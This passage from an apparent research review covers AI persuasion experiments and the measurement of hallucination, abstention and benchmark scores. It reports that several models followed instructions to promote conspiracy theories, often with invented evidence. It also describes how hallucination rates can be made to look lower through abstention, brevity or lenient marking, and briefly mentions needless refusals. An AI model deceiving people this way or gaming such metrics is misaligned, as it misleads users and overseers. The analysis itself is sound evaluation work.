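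Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations. This matters because 43 per cent of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator almost always kept those wrong answers. If the translator presents right and wrong answers equally well, readers will be no better at telling them apart. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker condition than the first section's definition of faithfulness.

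### Instructing a model to argue for either side

Researchers can also tell a model to persuade people without training it to do so. This shows how well people resist a false case when the model makes it as strongly as it can, but not what RLHF teaches a model. The headline experiment described earlier did this with single explanations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used conversations, in four studies with 3,996 American adults.

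People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part, which left room for belief to move in either direction. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, with the side chosen at random, and participants rated their belief again. An automatic fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three studies as false, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

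Except in the third study, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
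| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, the first two versions of GPT-4o raised belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as they lowered it when arguing against it. But very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first study, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against it moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

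GPT-4o could be persuasive even though most of its claims in favour of the theories were not false. In each of the first two studies, belief in the theory rose by 11 or 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Such an argument is invalid even if its premises are true, and a fact-checker who looked up each claim separately would find little wrong with it.

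### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, standard GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, which was usually the wrong side, this cut its effect by about 60 per cent, from 11.9 to 4.6 points. The instruction made little difference when it argued against one.

The reduction had two causes. In 14.8 per cent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but with only 64 per cent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues say that the overall reduction came largely from the model not following the instruction, but their figures suggest that the two causes mattered about equally.

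This comparison is exploratory because the researchers did not register the third study in advance and recruited its participants separately from those in the second study, who were about 11 years older on average. Still, the instruction probably worked, given the size of the difference and the much lower share of false claims. It is less clear that it would help against someone who wants to mislead people, since that person could leave it out.

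Safeguards built into the model are harder to remove. In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence but tried to promote the theory in only 21.4 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which also had their developers' default safeguards in place, followed the instruction to promote the theory in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations.

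### Corrections, trust and sharing

After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the model might have misled them. GPT-4o then corrected the false claims in another conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The new belief was therefore easy to reverse, at least straight away, though people outside an experiment may never get a correction. The result doesn't show that participants had become better at judging arguments, because they had again followed the most recent model they talked to, this time after a warning about the previous one.

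Participants' ratings gave little sign that they had noticed anything wrong. In the first study, they rated arguments for the theories as stronger than arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), and found the two models about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among those who heard the case for the theory. In a pooled analysis of all four studies, however, the model that argued against the theory received somewhat better ratings. It is therefore unclear which side people rated more highly, but neither analysis found that people trusted the misleading model much less.

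In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 percentage points, even though private belief rose by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. Nobody published the posts, but the difference suggests that people can be persuaded by an argument and still hesitate to endorse it publicly.

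## The theory of scoring answers, errors and abstentions

A model rewarded only for right answers, like the maths model at the start of the prover-verifier experiments, gains nothing by answering "I don't know". Most tests of language models score answers the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate.

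### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives one point for the right date and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. The same holds for any question with a right answer, because whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer must have a probability above zero.

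Kalai and colleagues also explain where the false answers come from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can learn a birthday only by seeing it often enough. They prove that in a simplified setting, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, but not to a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know", which would never hallucinate.

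Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but its test scores would fall. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model mark each response out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors might get 5 or 6. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. This is plausible, and three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't measure how much hallucination these choices cause.

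### A penalty for errors

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). The expected score then simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A threshold of 0 gives no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

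The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to classify something. Researchers write the rule in several ways, which can make equivalent scores look different. For t = 0.75, three common scales are:

| Scale | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
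| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Expected score of p − t | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

All three rank models identically. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use the last one in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* and point out that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain but no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues go further by stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In a later version of the paper, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy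 from 49 to 42 per cent, but with a stated penalty of 1 it raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

The safeguard improved all four scores even when the researchers deducted a point for errors without telling the models, so the penalty alone was enough to make it look worthwhile. They also report that the safeguard helps when errors carry no penalty, but there the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

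Developers can also reward models on this scale during training, but the results have been mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining models with different abstention rewards, using a method called TruthRL, hardly changed the share of questions they answered.

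### One hundred questions, three models

An invented example shows what the penalty does. Model A answers all 100 questions on a test. Model B is the same model with a filter that withholds its 50 least confident answers, of which 8 were right and 42 wrong. Model C is a better model that also abstains on 50 questions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| Wrong | 60 | 18 | 8 |
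| Abstentions | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −140 | −22 | 18 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 60% | 18% | 8% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 60% | 36% | 16% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 26% | 14% |

A model loses 3 points for each error, so A scores 40 − 180 = −140, B scores 32 − 54 = −22 and C scores 42 − 24 = 18. B has the lowest ordinary accuracy, at 32 per cent, but with the penalty it scores much higher than A. It still scores lower than a model that abstained on every question, which would score 0. Terven and colleagues show that a score is positive only if the share of attempted questions that the model gets right is greater than t. That share is 64 per cent for B and 84 per cent for C.

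B's filter still helped. The answers it withheld were right only 16 per cent of the time, so withholding them raises the score at any threshold above 0.16. B scores below zero because it withheld too few. For example, if 18 of its 20 most confident answers were right, B would score 12 by giving only those 20.

### What to divide the errors by

B's developer could truthfully announce that the filter cut hallucinations by 70 per cent (from 60 to 18 per cent of all questions) or by 40 per cent (from 60 to 36 per cent of attempts). The three denominators in the table answer different questions:

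- All questions: how often does someone who asks a question get a false answer?
- Questions attempted: how often is an answer false, once the model has given one?
- Questions not answered correctly: when the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of abstaining?

A model can improve on two of these measures by withholding answers at random. If A withheld half its answers this way, it would have about 20 right and 30 wrong. Its errors would fall from 60 to 30 per cent of all questions, and from 100 to 38 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but would remain 60 per cent of attempts.

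The last denominator can also make a better model look worse. If C learned the answers to 30 of the questions it now abstains on, it would have 72 right answers, 20 abstentions and still only 8 errors. But its errors as a share of questions not answered correctly would rise from 14 to 29 per cent, because the number of those questions would fall from 58 to 28.

Counting errors per attempt avoids both problems but doesn't measure how many questions a model answers. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right with one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The first makes fewer errors however we count them, but it correctly answers only about 5 per cent of all questions, compared with 72 per cent for the second. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second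 might also be 99 per cent accurate if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was most confident about.

Any single score has to give abstentions some value. As Zhang and colleagues explain, accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the error rate over all questions counts it the same as a right one. Subtracting that error rate from accuracy puts an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer, which is the same as setting t to 0.5.

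### The error-coverage curve

Researchers can avoid choosing one value by plotting errors against coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. They keep only the answers where the model's confidence is above a threshold and calculate what share of those are wrong. Repeating this for every threshold produces what is usually called a risk-coverage curve.

A and B are two points on the same curve, and any developer can move from A to B by raising the threshold. This lowers coverage from 100 to 50 per cent and the share of answers that are wrong from 60 to 36 per cent. At 20 per cent coverage, that share would be 10 per cent, which is lower than C's 16 per cent even though C is the better model. C has fewer errors than B at the same coverage, so it lies on a lower curve.

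A fair comparison therefore needs equal coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error rates at 80 and 90 per cent coverage, along with the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where a smaller area is better. Comparing two systems at one coverage level is weaker evidence than comparing their whole curves, because the curves can cross.

Even a real shift may have nothing to do with abstaining. C could have withheld exactly the same 50 questions as B and corrected ten of B's 18 wrong answers. It would then know more than B but be no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with this formula, which compares a method with the original model it started from:

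error rate = r₀/c − G(answering) − ((1 − c)/c) × G(distinguishing)

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate with no abstentions, and c is coverage. G(answering) is the number of answers the method corrected minus the number it spoiled, all divided by the number of questions attempted. G(distinguishing) is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong. For B, starting from A, the formula gives 1.2 − 0 − 0.84, or 36 per cent. For the version of C just described, it gives 1.2 − 0.20 − 0.84, or 16 per cent.

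Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which rewards right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. They compared the trained models with the original ones, using an external filter to match their coverage. Across nine combinations of model and question set, an average of 84.3 per cent of the trained models' abstentions were on questions that the original models got wrong. The figure was 59.5 per cent for a crude filter based on the probability of the answer's words, and 84.6 per cent for a stronger one that sampled several answers and measured how far their meanings varied. The training was meant to teach abstention, but its remaining advantage came from better answers.

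Better selection can also lower the curve. Terven and colleagues left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. On trivia questions, the component raised coverage from a simpler filter's 20.2 per cent to 30.9 per cent and cut errors from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent of attempts. Raising a threshold couldn't normally do both. But on a second set of questions it scored below zero, so it had not learned a general ability to recognise errors.

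### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination, measured for readers in earlier sections, here means how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.5 it should answer everything, and with 0.75 it should answer nothing. A model with a confidence of 0.3 in every right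 answer and 0.2 in every wrong one would be very badly calibrated, but a developer could remove all its errors by setting the threshold at 0.25.

Calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get every question wrong, report zero confidence each time and still have a perfect calibration score.

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25 per cent of them wrong, to show the effect of weak discrimination. Confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, but the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlapped. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 71 per cent of the time (this figure is called the AUROC, and guessing gives 50 per cent). To cut errors from 25 to 5 per cent, the model had to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers.

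That 5 per cent is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstained. At that point the model answers 36 per cent of questions correctly and 5 per cent incorrectly, so about 12 per cent of the answers a user sees are wrong. Under the distributions in the paper's appendix, the model would have to withhold about 97 per cent of its right answers to reduce that share to 5 per cent. The exact figure depends on the extreme end of an invented distribution, but a demanding standard can clearly require withholding far more right answers than the paper's headline number suggests.

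The AUROC in the simulation is realistic for the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, where it was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. At 0.85, reaching their 5 per cent target would mean losing about 28 per cent of right answers, and the loss would fall below 5 per cent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truth from error well enough, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their figures come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, some of them on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and low scores from existing methods don't show that a better method is impossible.

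They propose letting the model answer but hedge more when its internal confidence is lower. They estimate this confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers conflict. They call the ability to recognise uncertainty and act on it metacognition, and redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error. Hedging would keep right answers that a strict threshold throws away. Under the new definition, it could also lower hallucination rates without any change in accuracy. If A put "I'm not sure, but" before its 50 least confident answers, its hallucinations would drop from 60 to 18, although it would still give 60 wrong answers.

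Whether that counts as progress depends on how readers respond to hedges. In the experiment by Park and colleagues described earlier, hedged wording didn't significantly change how much readers agreed with a text. Hedges also have to be informative. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

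### Hallucination F1

Another approach asks whether a model answers what it knows and abstains on the rest. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, combine two shares. Precision is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Recall is the number of right answers divided by that number plus the number of unnecessary abstentions, meaning abstentions on questions the model could have answered. Hallucination F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

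F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Nobody can directly observe what a model knows, so Altinisik and colleagues assume that it knew an answer if the original model, before any attempt to reduce hallucination, got the question right. They therefore count an abstention as unnecessary if the original model answered the question correctly. B abstained on 8 of the 40 questions that A answered correctly, so its precision is 32/50, its recall is 32/40 and its F1 is 0.71. A's precision is 0.40 and its recall is 1 by definition, so its F1 is 0.57.

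This makes the measure suitable only for comparing methods applied to the same original model. If C has a different origin, its abstentions don't show which answers it knew. The assumption also treats lucky guesses as knowledge. If the original model correctly guessed a date, abstaining on that question later counts as a mistake, even though a cautious person would also abstain.

F1 also has a penalty for errors built into it, which may not suit the user. Altinisik and colleagues compared several methods on the model Gemma 2 9B. One version of their own method, VeriFY, gave 74.7 per cent right answers and 10.0 per cent wrong ones, for an F1 of 91.2. An older method, knowledge probing, gave 64.3 per cent right and 6.9 per cent wrong, for an F1 of 86.4. VeriFY's share of right answers was thus 10.4 points higher, and its share of wrong answers 3.1 points higher. Under the penalty rule, VeriFY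 is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3.4 times the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.77. At a threshold of 0.9, knowledge probing would be the better choice despite its lower F1.

### Costs that vary and answers that fit no category

A fixed penalty treats all errors alike, though some do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. Users also rarely say how confident they want a model to be. Stating the penalty makes a test fair, but its threshold may still be wrong for a particular patient or programmer. Publishing the numbers of right answers, errors and abstentions lets people apply their own penalty. In the example, C beats B at every threshold because it has more right answers and fewer errors, while the choice between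 A and B depends on the threshold.

Abstentions can also be hard to recognise. Terven and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting only the exact reply "IDK", but an ordinary chatbot might write "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1987", or ask what the user means. Suppose 10 of B's 18 wrong answers contained a hedge like this, none of its right answers did, and a lenient marker counted those 10 as abstentions. B would then have 8 errors, the same number as C, and its score would rise from −22 to 8 even though its answers were the same.

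A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of marking mistakes. If a marker rejects a right answer because of an unfamiliar spelling, the model loses 1 point under ordinary accuracy but 4 points at t = 0.75.

Longer answers fit the scheme least well because they mix true and false claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. An all-or-nothing rule suits a proof, whose conclusion can depend on every step, better than a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't undermine a correct list of publications.

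Counting each claim separately brings back the problem of coverage. A biography with 18 true claims and 2 false ones has a 10 per cent error rate, and a model can reduce that to zero by writing only the four claims it is surest of. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found this effect when training two small models. Strict penalties for unsupported claims made long answers safer but less detailed, while rewarding only coverage of expected content restored detail but reduced accuracy. The best compromise combined rewards for support, coverage and relevance, without letting one unsupported claim cancel the whole reward.

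## Benchmark comparisons: whether a lower hallucination rate is real

In the last section's example, a developer could truthfully claim to have cut hallucinations by 70 or 40 per cent with a model that had learned nothing new. Real benchmarks allow more ways of doing this. A rate can fall because a model declines more questions, makes fewer or vaguer claims, is marked more leniently, has already seen the questions, or faces an easier mix of them. Published figures can often rule out some of these explanations.

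### One score, two hallucination rates

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on randomly chosen subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places, works and organisations. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions tell models to say so if they don't know the subject well enough.

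A program first looks for abstentions. It then compares each remaining response with the subject's Wikipedia description and counts the response as a hallucination if the two are too different. Only responses that match the description go on to a check of the three facts. Two small models had the same matching rate:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.80% | 38.80% |
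| Did not match (hallucinated) | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Requested facts wrong or missing, in matching responses | 52.46% | 51.67% |

Each model gave a matching response to 38.80 per cent of questions, but a response counts as matching if it is about the right thing, even if it gets facts wrong. More than half the requested facts in these responses were wrong or missing. Of all the facts the benchmark asked for, Llama supplied about 18.4 per cent correctly and Gemma about 18.8 per cent.

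Caution alone does not explain Llama's lower hallucination rate. If Gemma had withheld responses at random until it attempted as few questions as Llama, its hallucination rate would have fallen only to about 41 per cent, and its rate of matching responses to about 27 per cent. Llama hallucinated less than that and still had a matching rate of 38.80 per cent. If the two models have knowledge of about equally many subjects, as Robertson and colleagues assume, Llama mostly abstained on subjects it would have got wrong.

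That assumption needs testing, because Llama achieved its 38.80 per cent on far fewer attempts. If it abstained at random, it would have matched about 56 per cent of descriptions by answering them all, compared with about 40 per cent for Gemma. Llama would then have more of the relevant knowledge than Gemma, but its abstentions would be poorly targeted. The nearly equal error rates on individual facts are slight evidence against this.

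Researchers could compare the models at equal coverage in two ways. They could make Llama answer every question. If it then matched about 40 per cent of descriptions, it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong; if it matched about 56 per cent, its abstentions were no better than random. They could also have Gemma withhold its least confident responses until it attempted 68.8 per cent of questions. If its hallucination rate fell close to 30 per cent, low confidence was already a sign of likely errors, but Gemma had been answering anyway.

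The matching program adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human judges on 78 to 79 per cent of responses. At the more permissive setting, which Robertson and colleagues preferred, the judges found that about a third of the responses it passed were not about the right subject.

The benchmark's overall accuracy score makes the two models look less similar than they are. Llama scored 28.89 per cent and Gemma 19.54 per cent, but the whole gap comes from credit for abstentions, each of which earns one of the three available points.

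GPT-5 mini, one of the larger models, had the lowest hallucination rate of all 25, at 7.69 per cent of the questions it attempted, compared with 8.20 per cent for GPT-5. But it declined 49.67 per cent of the questions, while GPT-5 declined only 10.07 per cent. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini supplied about 33 per cent of all the requested facts correctly, and GPT-5 about 63 per cent. Choosing between them by hallucination rate would therefore mean picking the model that gives about half as much correct information.

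### A test that a refusal machine would pass

Some tests can't detect this loss. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and left the space for supporting documents empty. Only abstaining counted as correct, so an answer from memory was marked as a hallucination even if it was true.

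GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo all scored 0 without instructions to abstain. With those instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62 per cent and the other two scored 100 per cent. Hintsanen also tried a filter that blocks an answer when three signals are weak on average: agreement between repeated answers, stability when the question is reworded, and overlap with the supplied documents. The filter blocked answers to 98 to 100 per cent of the questions. But the test supplied no documents, so the third signal was always zero, which made the filter more likely to block answers.

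A program that replied "ABSTAIN" to everything would also score 100 per cent. Hintsanen accurately describes the test as a measure of whether a system enforces abstention, but the test can't show whether a system abstains only when it should.

A second test of 50 questions included 10 that the models could answer from the supplied text. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of those 10, with or without the filter. The 100-question test could not have revealed these needless refusals, but with only 10 answerable questions, the true rate of such refusals could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. A model that refused every question would still score 80 per cent on the second test. GPT-4o mini with the filter alone also scored 80 per cent, but it was clearly more useful because it answered all 10 answerable questions correctly.

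### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs one of the most widely quoted hallucination benchmarks. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original set of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. Models have no search or other tools, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. An automatic marker puts each response into one of four categories: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two scores come from these counts:

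Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score penalises wrong answers as much as it rewards right ones, so a model that always abstained would score 0. In November 2025 that would have put it fourth out of 36 models. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, which journalists often miss. When Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 per cent, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this didn't mean 91 per cent of its answers were false. The model answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 42 per cent of them.

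A model with a lower hallucination rate can give less reliable answers. In the original results, the hallucination rate was 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 64 per cent for Grok 4. But Haiku got only 16 per cent of the questions right and about 22 per cent wrong, while Grok 4 got about 39 per cent right and 39 per cent wrong. When Haiku answered, it was therefore more likely to be wrong than Grok 4.

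Artificial Analysis released a revised version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both about 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest, at 8 per cent.

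Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12 per cent. The model failed to answer 21 per cent of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57 per cent. Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but its hallucination rate is roughly 14 times as high as Gemini 4 Carbon's.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that get at least 45 per cent of the questions right, but describes it as hallucinating 4.2 per cent "of the time". The rate is a share of the questions Carbon did not get right, which are at most 55 per cent of the total, so it was wrong on no more than about 2.3 per cent of all questions. Fable 5.2 is probably the better choice for someone who needs as many correct answers as possible, but Carbon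 is better if a wrong answer does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

### Falls with and without new knowledge

The same subtraction helps explain why the hallucination rate fell from one version of a model to another. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

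| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Google's newer model cut the hallucination rate by nearly 40 percentage points but barely changed the number of right answers. Almost all of the reduction came from the newer model abstaining or giving a partly correct answer where the older model would have been wrong. This benefits users, but it isn't evidence that the newer model has more factual knowledge. Filtering out the older model's least confident answers might have achieved much of the same reduction, but testing this would require the older model's error-coverage curve.

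The hallucination rate fell less for Anthropic's newer model, but its results are more impressive. The share of wrong answers halved, and right answers rose by 12 percentage points. More abstention can't explain this, because the remaining responses, which include abstentions, stayed at about 9 per cent. The comparison uses two versions of the test, and the Fable 5.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page for the earlier version. But removing easy questions lowered most models' scores, so this change probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

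Checking published figures against one another can also expose mistakes. One earlier results page listed a hallucination rate of 0 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus. In the original paper, the model had 36 per cent accuracy and a net score of 4.8, which implies a rate of about 49 per cent, so the zero was probably a data error.

These results cover short factual answers, so they don't show whether a model's reasoning is sound. They also don't show how a model performs with a search engine. The results depend on an automatic marker, which in the original version was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human markers better than the three alternatives they tried.

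Developers' own announcements can be much harder to assess. In November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon. *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the model had the lowest hallucination rate so far in internal tests on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The article gives no rate, no earlier figure for comparison and no definition of a hallucination. Neon may well make things up less often than its predecessors, but the claim as reported is equally compatible with a model that writes shorter progress reports, stops to ask the user more often, or had easier coding tasks.

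### How much the marker matters

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a hallucination rate can change even when the model and its answers stay the same. The researchers collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small models, 900 in all. A person labelled each answer as hallucinated or not, looking up facts where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81).

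Seven automatic markers then labelled the same answers under different instructions. Under a strict instruction, they counted any claim that the reference answer didn't support, and under a factual one, only claims that were false or contradicted the reference. This difference matters because reference answers are often only a word or two long. If the reference answer for the capital of Australia is "Canberra", then "Canberra, which lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne" is true but partly unsupported.

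The published error counts imply these hallucination rates:

| Marker | Llama 3 8B's answers | Gemma 2 9B's answers | Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

Mistral 7B's hallucination rate ranged from 13 to 99 per cent, depending on who marked it. With Llama 3 8B as the marker, Mistral appeared to be the most truthful of the three models, although the human marker found it the least truthful.

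A marker's strength doesn't predict how many errors it makes. Of the 499 answers that the human had passed, two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly flagged 381 and 84 respectively under the strict instruction. A quick check wouldn't have identified the lenient marker, Llama 3 8B. Valjakka and colleagues gave every marker six simple test cases, and Llama 3 8B got all six right but then missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations.

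The human labels also contain errors, and they are based on the factual definition of hallucination. Someone who wants a summary to contain nothing beyond its source has good reason to prefer the strict definition. But a developer who switches definitions between two reports can claim a much lower hallucination rate without having improved the model.

### Shorter and vaguer answers

Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether extra detail was causing the false flags. They took 138 answers that the human had judged correct, cut each one down to its core answer, and had them marked again under the strict instruction. Before the cuts, the marker flagged 73 as hallucinations (52.9 per cent). Afterwards it flagged 32 (23.2 per cent). It cleared 45 that it had flagged before and flagged 4 that it had passed.

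All 138 answers were correct throughout, so the rate more than halved without removing any error that the human had found. A developer could get a similar reduction from a marker like this one by training a model to be brief. The effect would probably be smaller under the factual instruction, which doesn't count true additions as errors.

Length makes marking less reliable even under that instruction. The three best automatic markers disagreed with the human on 4 to 5 per cent of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. This is weaker evidence than the shortening experiment, because long and short answers often answered different kinds of question. Long answers may also be harder to judge, and the two human labellers agreed somewhat less on answers that hit the length limit.

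Even if every claim is marked correctly, longer answers look worse when a single false claim makes the whole response count as false. If 5 per cent of a model's claims are false, independently of one another, an answer with 5 claims will contain at least one falsehood about 23 per cent of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 64 per cent. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found this effect with 2,170 questions about images. Google's Gemini models wrote long answers and did badly when the researchers scored each response as a whole. When the researchers scored each claim separately, Gemini was not substantially more prone to fabrication than OpenAI's GPT models.

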